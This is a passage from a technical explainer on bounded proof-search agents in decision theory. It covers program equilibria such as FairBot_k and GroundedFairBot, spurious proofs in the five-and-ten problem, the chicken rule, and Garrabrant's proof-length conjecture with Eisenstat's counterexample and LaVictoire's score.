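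A good theorem prover can still find many proofs quickly, and we know roughly what the proof looks like for FairBot_k against its copy. But the bounded Löb theorem needs the premise that the agent cooperates whenever a proof of at most k symbols exists. FairBot_k's code guarantees this because its search is complete. An agent that relied on an incomplete prover would defect whenever the prover failed to find a proof, even if one existed, so the system would have to prove separately that the prover finds it. This is why Slepnev's programs, which may try heuristics first, have to fall back on the full search.

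Duclaux and colleagues call the search "computationally impractical" and do not run their programs. No published program from 2025 or 2026 seems to run a bounded proof search for two such agents.

### Proving what the programs do

Duclaux and colleagues prove the outcome of each match as a theorem in Lean. A theorem can cover every k, or every sufficiently large k, while running FairBot_k would give the outcome for only one value of k, if it ever finished.

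The formalization starts from Foundation, an existing Lean library for mathematical logic that already had arithmetic, Gödel codes and a definition of proof. It adds ten definitions, including the length of a proof, the bounded box and an evaluator that specifies what each program plays. Since programs in the collection can also simulate each other, the evaluator has a limited number of steps, called fuel, and a program counts as playing an action if the evaluator returns that action for some amount of fuel. Every theorem about a match follows a fixed template, and the build checks that each pair of programs either has a proved outcome or is explicitly stated to be open.

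The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The code took roughly two months to write and contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Only about 20,000 of its 159,000 lines deal with the outcomes of the matches.

Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each proof, cannot check whether a definition means what the researchers intended. If their definition of proof length left out some symbols, every theorem could be correct and still describe the wrong agents. A sceptical reader therefore has to read the ten definitions and trust the Foundation library, but can skip most of the remaining code.

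### Simulating the opponent

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. If two programs both do this, each run starts another and they never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is to cooperate without looking in a small share of cases. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, calls the program ε-grounded Fair Bot:

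```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, each run either returns C at once or starts a run of the other program. With probability 1, this chain eventually reaches a run that returns C at once. Each earlier run then copies that answer, so both players always cooperate. A chain has 1/ε runs on average, which is 100 if ε is 0.01. Only one of the two programs needs an ε above zero.

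An opponent cannot gain by defecting if ε is small enough. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects), an opponent that cooperates with probability p gets

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

on average. This rises with p as long as ε is below 1/2, so full cooperation is the best reply. Oesterheld uses slightly different payoffs, for which ε can be as high as 2/3.

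GroundedFairBot needs no proof system, so nobody has to assume that one is sound or calculate a threshold. It also cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is too complicated to prove within k symbols, provided they finish running. Oesterheld had written a version in the programming language Scheme by 2018.

Unlike FairBot_k, GroundedFairBot can be exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and then gets 0. A smaller ε reduces this risk but makes the chains longer. GroundedFairBot can also be unlucky against an opponent that chooses at random, because the action it copies comes from a separate run and may differ from the opponent's final action.

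Duclaux and colleagues point out that a completed simulation amounts to a proof of what the simulated program does. Simulation requires no search, but it takes as long as the opponent takes to run. A proof search can, in principle, find a short proof about a very long computation, as when FairBot_k proves what its copy will do without running it.

Oesterheld shows, mostly without considering limits on proof length, that the two kinds of program cooperate with each other. GroundedFairBot's code ensures that it cooperates if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that GroundedFairBot will. By Löb's theorem, both cooperate. The same reasoning works with the bounded theorem once k is large. To allow proofs about a random program, Oesterheld gives the program an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. With ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates at once if the first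 three bits are zero, and a proof can treat the two cases separately.

CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against GroundedFairBot, this implication follows directly from GroundedFairBot's last line, without Löb's theorem, so a fairly small limit should be enough. PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that defect against DefectBot, which GroundedFairBot does only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore adjusts PrudentBot to require that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, and PrudentBot defects if θ is higher.

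These results cover the programs' outputs but not their running times. When GroundedFairBot meets FairBot_k, it has to run FairBot_k's proof search in all but a fraction ε of cases, so it has the exponential running time it was meant to avoid.

Simulation has limits in larger games too. In 2004, Tennenholtz used programs that compare source code to show which payoffs program equilibria can achieve in general. Oesterheld notes that neither simulation nor the proof-based approaches can recover that result for every number of players. Levine reports that a 2025 paper by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer characterised the equilibria that simulation-based programs can reach.

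## When do valid but spurious proofs mislead a bounded agent?

FairBot and its relatives search for proofs about an opponent. An agent that searches for proofs about the results of its own actions also faces spurious proofs, which are valid proofs of "A()=a → U()=u" that exist only because the agent doesn't take a. Most are far too long for the agent to find. A spurious proof does harm when the agent finds it before choosing an action and rejects a because of it.

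### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5: return 5
```

Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that looks for a proof of one sentence covering both actions, with x and y chosen from 0, 5 and 10. With an explicit limit of k symbols, it looks like this:

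```
def A():
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a valid proof of
           "(A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y)"
           for some x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five pays more. When k is large, it finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the five pays less. When k is too small for the search to find a proof, the agent takes the ten.

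To see why, let p(k) be the sentence "(A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=0)", where A() has the limit k. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. The agent then finds a proof with x > y, either this one or an earlier one, and returns 5. U() returns 5 too, so the first half of p(k) is true. The second half is true because A() does not return 10. PA can verify this reasoning from the two programs, for all k at once:

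⊢ ∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)).

Then p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every large enough k, by the version of the bounded Löb theorem that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their system. The agent finds a proof with x > y and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant use the ordinary Löb theorem and an agent with enough time. The bounded theorem shows that a fixed limit doesn't remove the problem, and that a larger limit can make an agent worse off. The agent here gets 10 when k is too small for the proof and 5 when k is above the threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, because how many symbols a Löbian argument adds is still an open problem on Levine's list. The agent also can't notice its error afterwards, because everything it proved is true and it received the 5 it expected.

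### The first proof or the best one

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent reacts only to proofs that favour the five. A fairer agent would accept a proof for any pair x and y and take whichever action the pair favours. Its choice would then depend on the order in which it searches through proofs.

Suppose the agent tries every proof of at most k symbols for one pair before it moves to the next, and begins with x = 5 and y = 0. Nothing can come before a proof of p(k), so the derivation still works and the agent takes the five for large k. If the agent instead tries shorter proofs first, it takes the ten, because it soon finds the non-spurious pair, x = 5 and y = 10, which can be proved in a few lines from the code of U().

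This protection may fail in worlds that are harder to predict. Suppose U() does a long calculation before it pays the 10. The honest proof has to follow the calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it. Demski and Garrabrant say that the shortest proof will then be spurious, but they don't derive this, and the argument for p(k) doesn't establish it. That argument needs PA to prove that a short proof of p(k) would make the agent take the five. An agent that tries short proofs first would take the five only if it found no proof favouring the ten earlier, and PA would need a failure certificate to rule out such a proof.

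Slepnev's loop from *What a reduction of “could” could look like* takes the best payoff over all proofs of at most L symbols, so the order of the proofs doesn't matter. Suppose L is large enough for the proof of "A()=10 → U()=10". The agent may also find a proof of "A()=10 → U()=0", but the payoff of 10 stays on its list. It would take the five only if it found a proof that doing so yields more than 10. Soundness rules out such a proof, as it did for the imaginary payoff of 1000, so the agent takes the ten.

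If L is too small for the genuine proof about the ten, the agent finds "A()=5 → U()=5" and takes the five. A spurious proof that the ten pays 0 would not change this choice. It would matter to an agent that extends its search until it has a payoff for every action. With a payoff only for the five, that agent would keep searching and might reach the genuine proof about the ten, but the spurious proof would supply the missing payoff and end the search too early.

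The loop is safe because it is a complete search for proofs, and a source of true sentences would not be enough. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined an agent that gets the probability of each sentence from a module and maximises expected payoff. The payoff is 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for any other action. The module gives 99% to "A()=1 → U()=1" and to "A()=2 → U()=5", so the agent takes action 2, and both sentences turn out to be true. A complete search would also have found the proof of "A()=1 → U()=1000", which this module can leave out.

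Another commenter on the same post suggested writing the agent's selection rule into its axioms: if one action implies a higher payoff than another, the agent doesn't take the other. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent could then immediately prove that it won't take the five, and from that prove "A()=5 → U()=100". But 100 is more than 10, so the same axiom implies that the agent won't take the ten either. Since it must take one of them, the axioms contradict each other. The rule that turns proofs into actions therefore has to stay outside the system in which the agent searches for proofs.

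### An agent that receives a harmful proof

Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for these agents. He gives an example in which a valid proof misleads an agent that only has to check it. The agent receives a proof P as input. If P proves that some action a is best, the agent takes a. Otherwise, it decides another way. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10.

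P has to describe how the agent responds to P itself, and no proof is long enough to contain statements that quote the whole of it. Slepnev therefore has a program Q produce the proof, so that the proof can refer to its own text as Q():

```
def A(P):
    if P proves, for some action a and payoff u,
       "A(Q())=a → U()=u, and A(Q())≠a → U()≤u":
        return a
    decide in some other way

def U():
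    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10
```

Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5", which means that action 1 is best. Q goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns it. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent returns 1, and U()=5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its condition is false. PA can therefore prove that if X has a proof, X is true, so by Löb's theorem X has a proof. The agent takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

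Q has no limit in this example, but the bounded Löb theorem gives the same result if Q stops at k symbols and k is large. Limiting the agent's own search doesn't protect it, because it doesn't search. It could refuse to read long proofs, but the proof of X needs only a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of the number of digits in k.

In the LessWrong discussion of the post (titled there *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher*), Nesov explained why Q is dangerous. An ordinary search accepts any proof about the actions, honest or spurious. Q skips honest proofs and continues until it finds the specific proof it was written to find. No other proof can reach the agent first, so PA can show that if X has a proof, then X is true. Slepnev noted that Q takes exponential time and asked whether a program could write out the proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem. He had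 tried this and failed, but thought it might be possible.

A designer could also build a search like Q by accident. Suppose the branch that returns 10 includes a long calculation. The valid, non-spurious proof that action 2 is best gets longer, but Slepnev points out that the spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it can skip that branch. A search that tries the actions with the likely shortest proofs first would then start with action 1 and might find the spurious proof. If the branch with the long calculation returns 0 instead, the same search may choose the right action because of a spurious proof.

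A reader asked whether some world could also mislead an agent that tries all proofs in order of length and acts on the first one. Slepnev didn't know. Another reader proposed several worlds that run proof searches themselves. One searches for a proof that action 1 is best and, if it finds one, gives a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. The second reader withdrew this example because the world finds its proof whatever the agent, so action 1 really is best. Slepnev questioned steps in the other attempts, and the thread did not settle the question.

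### Predicting the agent from its search order

For one class of agents, the search order determines exactly when a spurious proof misleads the agent. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents with an oracle for provability in PA. Each agent has a finite list of actions and, for every action, an order in which it tests the possible payoffs. For each action a, the agent asks the oracle whether PA proves "A()=a → U()=u", trying the payoffs u in that order, and records the first one the oracle confirms. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the action later in its list.

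The worlds are simple. The payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and PA can prove the true payoff of each action.

For any action, the agent can record only the true payoff or the first payoff it tests, and the order of the other payoffs makes no difference. If the oracle confirms a payoff other than the true one, PA proves two different payoffs for the action, and so proves that the agent doesn't take it. PA therefore proves every payoff for that action, including the first on the list, and the agent records that one.

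Given two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff tested for the better action is too low in two comparisons. It has to be below the true payoff of the worse action, and also below the first payoff tested for the worse action. In the five-and-ten problem with possible payoffs 0, 5 and 10, and with ties going to the ten, the outcomes are:

| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | The agent takes |
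|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | the five |
| 0 | 0 | the ten |
| 0, 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 | the ten |

The agent goes wrong in two of the nine combinations. In both, if it found a proof that it won't take the ten, it would record 0 for the ten and 5 or 10 for the five, so it would take the five. PA can therefore show that if "A()≠10" is provable in PA, then it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. With more than two actions, Benson-Tilsen's algorithm goes through the list once, comparing the current candidate with the next action by the same rule and keeping the winner, and the agent takes the last winner.

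The same thing can happen under a limit. Suppose the agent tests possible payoffs by searching all proofs of at most L symbols, starting with 0 for the ten and 5 for the five. If "A()≠10" has a proof of at most L/2 symbols, adding a few symbols gives a proof that the ten pays 0, which fits within the limit for large L. The agent then records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. By the bounded Löb theorem with f(L) = L/2, it follows that the agent takes the five for all large L.

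An agent can protect itself by testing an artificial infinite payoff first for every action. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take a, the agent would record the infinite payoff for a, and it would then take a or another action that PA had also proved it doesn't take. PA is sound, so this can't happen, and every payoff the agent records is true. Testing the infinite payoff first has the same effect as the chicken rule. If payoffs have a maximum, the agent can test that first instead. It may then wrongly record the maximum for an action it doesn't take, but only when the action it does take really pays the maximum. Benson-Tilsen concludes that no other search order guarantees the best payoff in every world of this kind.

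His proof needs two possible payoffs above the lowest of the first payoffs tested. The lower of the two is for the action that the agent wrongly prefers, and the higher is for the action it misses. Such a pair always exists when payoffs have no upper bound, but it may not when the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. For example, an agent that tests 10 first for the five and 5 first for the ten, and breaks ties in favor of the ten, also gets the best payoff, whatever payoffs the two actions have.

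Benson-Tilsen later posted a stronger result, which he said made the paper obsolete. It covers every agent that learns about its world only by asking the oracle about the payoffs of its actions, and that halts on any consistent set of answers. If payoffs are unlimited and such an agent does as well as possible in all simple worlds, it must apply the chicken rule to each action in turn and then take the action with the highest provable payoff. Suppose the agent doesn't apply the rule to some action a. Löb's theorem then gives a proof that it doesn't take a in some simple world, and this proof doesn't depend on a's payoff. Raising a's payoff above all the others gives another simple world, in which the agent still doesn't take a and so misses the best payoff. The result doesn't extend to worlds with several such agents, because PA may not be able to prove the payoff of any action in those worlds.

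Slepnev's 2010 loop has no explicit chicken rule, but it also finds the best action in simple worlds once L is large enough, because it applies the rule implicitly. If "A()≠a" had a proof slightly shorter than L, the loop would find proofs of "A()=a → U()=u" for enormous payoffs u, and would choose a over any action whose proved payoff is accurate. Taking the best payoff over all proofs of at most L symbols therefore works like a chicken rule with M slightly below L.

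### The chicken rule under a limit

Nesov devised the chicken rule to deal with spurious proofs. An oracle agent applies it to proofs of every length. A bounded agent applies it up to a limit M, before it searches for consequences up to its limit L:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if some string of at most M symbols
           is a valid proof of "A()≠a":
            return a
    search for consequences in proofs of at most L symbols
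    return the action that this search favours
```

If PA is consistent, the first loop never returns anything, because PA could also prove "A()=a" by tracing the program.

The limit M has to be more than twice L. Suppose "A()=a → U()=u" and "A()=a → U()=v" each have a proof of at most L symbols, where u and v are different. Joining the two proofs and adding c symbols to conclude that U() cannot return both payoffs, and so A() does not return a, gives a refutation of a with at most 2L + c symbols. If M is at least 2L + c, the first loop would have found a refutation and acted on it, so a consistent system never has both proofs.

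So if the honest consequence of each action has a proof of at most L symbols, the agent finds no other consequences. The search order then doesn't matter, nor does whether the agent stops at the first payoff it finds for each action.

The rule also blocks the Löbian derivation in the five-and-ten problem. A short proof of p(k) contains the claim that the ten pays 0. Together with the ordinary proof that it pays 10, this gives a refutation of the ten, meaning a proof of "A()≠10". The first loop would find a refutation, and if it checks the ten first, the agent would take the ten and make p(k) false. So PA can no longer prove that a short proof of p(k) would make p(k) true. But if M is smaller than the length of the sentence "A()≠10", the first loop can't find any refutation of the ten, and the original derivation works again.

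In this form, the rule requires the designer to know in advance how long the honest proofs are. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) lets the agent set its own limits. The agent searches until it has proved at least one consequence of every action, and L is the length of the longest of these proofs. It then searches for refutations of its actions shorter than 10^L. If it finds one, it takes the refuted action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best payoff it has found.

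Suppose this agent finds a spurious proof of s symbols, and the honest proof about the same action has h symbols. Together they give a refutation of about s + h + c symbols. The agent is safe if this length is below 10^L, and L is at least s. Any proof has to state its conclusion, which includes the code of U(), so L is fairly large and 10^L is far more than enough in simple worlds. Slepnev concedes that the agent will fail if the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the honest ones, but he had not found a world where they are.

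A commenter asked why the second search has to be so long, since a limit of L + 1 would already exclude every spurious proof that first proves "A()≠a". Slepnev agreed that this should work in practice and said that the faster-growing limit mainly made it easier to prove things about the agent. But a Löbian proof need not contain a separate refutation of the action. It may refute the action only when combined with the honest proof, and the guarantee then requires the full s + h + c symbols.

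Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unattractive even though his theorem supports it. An agent that follows the rule deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities, for which a spurious proof corresponds to conditioning on an action of probability 0. Requiring such an agent to take any action of probability 0 may leave that action with only an infinitesimal probability.

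A reader of *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* suggested preventing spurious proofs by giving the agent a small chance of taking any action, since it then can't prove that it won't take a. Slepnev replied with Newcomb's problem, in which the world contains both the agent and the predictor's copy of it. If both draw on the same random source, the setup in effect specifies where the agent's copies are. If they draw on separate sources, a random choice by one reveals nothing about the other, and the agent still has to reason about its own code.

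Demski and Garrabrant add that a random action shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In their example, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft that happens only by chance might go unpunished, but an agent that steals by policy doesn't get the job.

### A spurious proof that the chicken rule misses

The rule catches a spurious consequence only when the agent could also prove a conflicting one. If the honest proof is too long, a single spurious consequence can survive. A post on the Alignment Forum describes a world in which this happens to an oracle agent. Here is the same idea with limits, for an agent whose M is 3L and which takes the best payoff it can prove:

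```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    if some string of at most M symbols
       is a valid proof of "A()≠10":
        return 0
    return 10
```

Taking the ten pays 10 unless the agent, applying its chicken rule, would find a proof in PA that it does not take the ten. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, because finding one would make the agent take the ten, which PA had ruled out. The ten therefore looks like the better choice, but the agent takes the five when the proof-length limit L is large.

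Let q be the sentence "A()=10 → U()=0", and suppose q has a proof of at most L symbols. The agent could take the ten in two ways. Its chicken rule might have found a refutation of the ten, in which case U() returns 0. Or it might have found a proof that taking the ten yields more than 5. Joining that proof to the proof of q would give a refutation of the ten with at most 2L + c symbols, which is within M when L is large, so the chicken rule would have applied first. The agent can therefore take the ten only when U() returns 0, so q is true.

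PA can verify this argument for all large L at once, so by the bounded Löb theorem, q has a proof of at most L symbols when L is large. The agent finds that proof and the easy proof that taking the five yields 5, so it takes the five. A chicken rule with a larger M wouldn't help if U() used the same M.

This doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen's result, because in his worlds the payoff depends only on the action, while here it also depends on what PA can prove about the action. The example matters even though a world can be built to make any given agent do badly, because the agent gets no warning here. Both the oracle agent and the bounded one find exactly one payoff for each action, just as they would in a world without spurious proofs. Eisenstat's *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses a similar bounded agent, for which there is a short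 proof that an action has a bad consequence, but every proof that the agent won't take that action is too long to find.

The usual explanation of the oracle case does not carry over to agents with a limit on proof length. PA can't prove that the oracle agent doesn't take the ten, so PA has models in which it does. In all of these models, PA "proves" that the agent doesn't take the ten, through a proof with a non-standard code number, and so taking the ten yields 0. The oracle agent in effect judges the ten by these models. PA can prove that the bounded agent doesn't take the ten by tracing its program, so PA has no model in which it does. The bounded agent has a short proof of q, but no proof that it doesn't take the ten is short enough for its chicken rule to find.

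The remedies for spurious proofs also differ. The original argument works only for an oracle agent that searches in PA, and such an agent needs a stronger system to avoid the spurious proof. A bounded agent can stay in PA if U() checks only proofs up to some fixed length M₀. Suppose the agent's chicken rule considers the ten first, and its proof-length limit L is a high enough power of M₀. PA should then have a proof, at most L symbols long, that no refutation of the ten has M₀ symbols or fewer. This proof would use the partial definitions of truth that keep proofs of Con(n) polynomial in n. The agent would then find the non-spurious proof that taking the ten yields 10, and take the ten.

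## Can proof length tell which counterfactual is real?

PA can prove that the bounded agent in the last example doesn't take the ten, so it also proves "A()=10 → U()=u" for every payoff u, whether 0, 10 or a million. One of these sentences ought to describe what the agent would have received for taking the ten, but they are all true and provable, so logic alone doesn't single one out.

The proofs of real and spurious counterfactuals can differ greatly in length. In the world where action 1 yields 3 and action 2 yields 7, a proof of "A()=1 → U()=3" takes a few lines from the code of U(). A proof of "A()=1 → U()=1000" must first show that A() doesn't return 1, which may require following the agent's whole search. If the agent uses the chicken rule, its designer can make this gap as wide as they like. Suppose the real counterfactual has a proof of 1,000 symbols, and the rule excludes any proof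 of up to a million symbols that the agent doesn't take the action. Then a proof of any other payoff for that action needs about 999,000 symbols, because the two proofs together show that the agent doesn't take it.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

In May 2015, at a decision theory workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, Scott Garrabrant turned this idea into a conjecture about any two sentences φ and ψ. He proposed that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than that of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ, meaning that ψ really would hold if φ did. Most participants felt that this couldn't be right, but they repeatedly failed to find good counterexamples and started calling the conjecture the "trolljecture".

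One of Garrabrant's examples shows the appeal of using proof length. 3SAT is an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "If 3SAT is in P, then P=NP" therefore has a short proof. If P and NP are different, "if 3SAT is in P, then P≠NP" is also true, but the only apparent way to prove it is to prove that P≠NP, which nobody has managed. A computer scientist would call the first consequence the real one, and it has the shorter proof.

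Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. "Legitimate counterfactual consequence" has no formal definition, and finding one would solve many open problems in decision theory. "Much shorter" could mean half as long until someone needed a stricter standard. He also didn't specify a proof system. PA might have no proof of φ → ¬ψ while a stronger system proves it in a few lines. That short proof might be why we reject ψ as a counterfactual consequence of φ.

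The conjecture gives a sufficient condition for a real consequence, and an early commenter pointed out that its converse looks false. Suppose 5263 = 3126. If anything intuitively follows, it is something like 5163 = 3026, by subtracting 100 from both sides. It doesn't seem to follow that some map needs five colours. But the assumption is so easy to refute that every sentence starting "if 5263 = 3126" has a short proof, including the one that ends "then 5163 ≠ 3026". No consequence has a much shorter proof than a conflicting one, so the conjecture doesn't identify which is real. The same problem arises with simple agents. If A() is a one-line program that returns 2, the proof of "A()=1 → U()=1000" is hardly longer than the proof of "A()=1 → U()=3".

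### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon found a case in which the much shorter proof belongs to the wrong consequence. The simplified version in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses a world whose payoff depends on something PA can't prove:

```
def U():
    if A() != 1: return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0

def A():
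    return 1 if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10", otherwise 2
```

Both need an oracle. Assuming that PA is consistent, action 1 seems to be worth 10, and replacing the call to A() in U() with the constant 1 does give 10. Yet PA proves "A()=1 → U()=0":

1. Suppose A()=1. By the agent's code, PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10".
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so from the agent's code it also proves "A()=1".
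3. Together these give a PA proof of "U()=10".
4. U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.
6. U() therefore returns 0.

PA can prove Gödel's theorem, so it can carry out the whole argument. Since PA is consistent, the first five steps also show that the agent doesn't take action 1. It takes action 2 and gets 5.

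PA can't prove the rival sentence, "A()=1 → U()≠0". Because PA can't prove its own consistency, it has models in which PA is inconsistent. In those models PA "proves" everything, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

Eisenstat adds a version in which both proofs exist, since a defender might object that the first version compares a proof with no proof at all. The agent now searches only proofs of at most n symbols, and U() stays the same. The six steps still work, and n appears in them only as a written number, so the proof of "A()=1 → U()=0" has O(log n) symbols. PA now also proves "A()=1 → U()=10", because it can prove that the agent returns 2 by tracing the agent's search. This second proof must have more than n symbols, because otherwise the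 agent would find it and take action 1, and the first five steps would make PA inconsistent.

For n = 10^100, the short proof has a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of 333, the number of binary digits of n, while the rival has more than 10^100 symbols. A stricter definition of "much shorter" doesn't help. Garrabrant had considered requiring the longer proof's length to exceed some computable function f of the shorter one's length. If f is increasing, the agent's limit can be f(10^9), which can be written briefly however large it is. The short proof should then have far fewer than a billion symbols, while the rival has more than f(10^9).

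Action 1 would yield 10 because PA is consistent, but neither proof contains this reason. The long proof is spurious, and a proof of about the same length shows that action 1 yields a million.

The bounded agent is an ordinary program, but U() still has to test whether PA is consistent. One could replace that test with a bounded consistency statement, Con(m), and the result would then depend on how m compares with the agent's limit, n. If n is a high enough power of m, PA has a proof of Con(m) within the agent's limit, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. If m is much larger than n, the six steps should still work, with a bounded form of Gödel's theorem at step 5, and the short proof again gives 0. A fully computable counterexample of this kind therefore needs n to be small compared with m.

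### The proof or the intuition?

Our intuitions about an agent whose choice is tied to the consistency of arithmetic may be unreliable, but Eisenstat defends them by pointing to the first step of the proof. That step argues from the agent's action back to the successful search that would have caused it, which is valid logic but, in his words, "causally backwards". He compares this with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To see what would happen if a sprinkler were on, we cut the arrows leading into the sprinkler, switch it on, and follow only the arrows leading out. The grass gets wet, but the season doesn't change. The proof leaves the arrow into the agent's action in place, and Eisenstat says that logic has no good equivalent of cutting it.

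When he first described the counterexample, he considered defending the proof on the grounds that counterfactuals might depend on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent, but an agent reasoning in PA doesn't, so it might treat the consistency of PA as something it controls. This didn't satisfy him. If PA merely lacked information, it should leave open what action 1 would yield, but it gives a definite answer, and that answer involves an unexpected connection between the action and PA's consistency.

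His diagnosis of the error is convincing, but it doesn't give a rule for avoiding it, because some backward reasoning seems legitimate. In another of Garrabrant's examples, Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a real consequence of "I take both boxes", even though the predictor filled the box or left it empty before the agent chose. To connect the choice with the box, you have to reason back from the action to the way the agent decides, and then forward to the forecast. Cutting every arrow into the action would break this connection too.

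Causal counterfactuals also obey some general rules, and one workshop participant checked whether provable implications obey them, taking "if x, then y" to mean that PA proves x → y. The first rule says that if x held, x would hold, and provable implications obey it trivially. They also obey the second, which says that if x would bring about w, then x alone has the same consequences as x and w together. The third rule says that if x and w would bring about y, and x and y would bring about w, then x alone would bring about y. Provable implications break this rule when y and w are sentences that PA can prove equivalent but can't prove from x. When both premises hold, the conclusion follows exactly if PA proves that x implies y or w.

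A reader thought the third rule's failure might be desirable, since two things that sustain each other can also both be absent. In any case, the rules don't detect Eisenstat's problem, because a notion of consequence can satisfy the first two and still give 0 for action 1. A length limit also weakens the second rule. Combining a proof of x → w with a proof that x and w imply y gives a longer proof of x → y, so a chain of short proofs may end in one that exceeds the limit.

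### LaVictoire's score

In Eisenstat's example, "A()=1 → U()=10" has a short proof from the code of U() in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom. In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, Patrick LaVictoire used this to revive the conjecture, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop.

His method starts from a set of axioms S that includes both the facts we want to keep and the false assumption, such as A()=1. If S is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, but some proofs are much shorter than others. Let d_S(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The score of φ is

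ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / (d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ)).

LaVictoire interprets the score as a kind of probability that φ would hold if S did. If S is consistent, every sentence it proves scores 1 and every sentence it refutes scores 0. If S is inconsistent, a sentence scores close to 1 when its proof is much shorter than its refutation. For example, if the proof has 100 symbols and the refutation has 9,900, the score is 0.99.

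For Eisenstat's original world, S is PA+1 together with A()=1. U()=10 follows from the code of U() in a few lines. Proving U()=0 apparently requires using Gödel's second theorem to show that the agent would take action 2 if PA were consistent, which contradicts A()=1. If the proof of U()=10 had 500 symbols and the proof of U()=0 had a million, U()=10 would score 0.9995. LaVictoire acknowledges that he may have missed a much shorter proof of U()=0.

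A commenter pointed out that people often add useful theorems to their axioms to speed up later proofs. If Gödel's second theorem were among the axioms, the proof of U()=0 might have only 700 symbols, and the score of U()=10 would fall to 0.58. The theorem is already provable in PA, so adding it as an axiom would change nothing about the agent or the world.

LaVictoire conjectured that high scores identify the correct counterfactuals if S contains PA+N for a large enough N. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. He limited the claim to agents and worlds that provability logic can describe, and to the judgement of an outside observer. He made no claim about what an agent would do if it chose its action by these scores.

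Two different payoffs can't both score much above 2/3. Let D be the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S, and ignore the few symbols needed to join proofs. A proof of U()=5 and a proof of U()=10 together give a contradiction, so at least one of them has D/2 symbols or more. Suppose it is the proof of U()=10. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the refutation of U()=10 has at most about D symbols, and the score of U()=10 is at most D/(D + D/2), which is 2/3. If the payoffs are complicated expressions and proving them different takes δ symbols, the limit rises to 2D/(3D − δ).

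So the score can strongly favour at most one payoff, but it isn't a true probability. The probability of φ always equals the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". The scores nearly satisfy this rule if φ, ψ or one of their negations has a proof much shorter than D. LaVictoire also gives a case where they probably don't. Suppose φ has a proof of D/2 symbols, an unrelated sentence θ has one of D/3, and ψ is "φ and θ". Then φ scores about 2/3, but "φ and ψ" scores about 6/11 and "φ and not ψ" at least about 1/4, for a total of at least about 0.80.

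The smaller D is, the further every score has to stay from 0 and 1. LaVictoire thinks this may be an advantage, because a mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about what would follow if 1+1 were 3. The history of set theory fits this idea less well, because before Russell discovered his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from axioms that lead to a contradiction in a few lines. A commenter suggested measuring how long a particular reasoner would take to find a proof, which would handle this case but make the score depend on the reasoner.

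### The second counterexample

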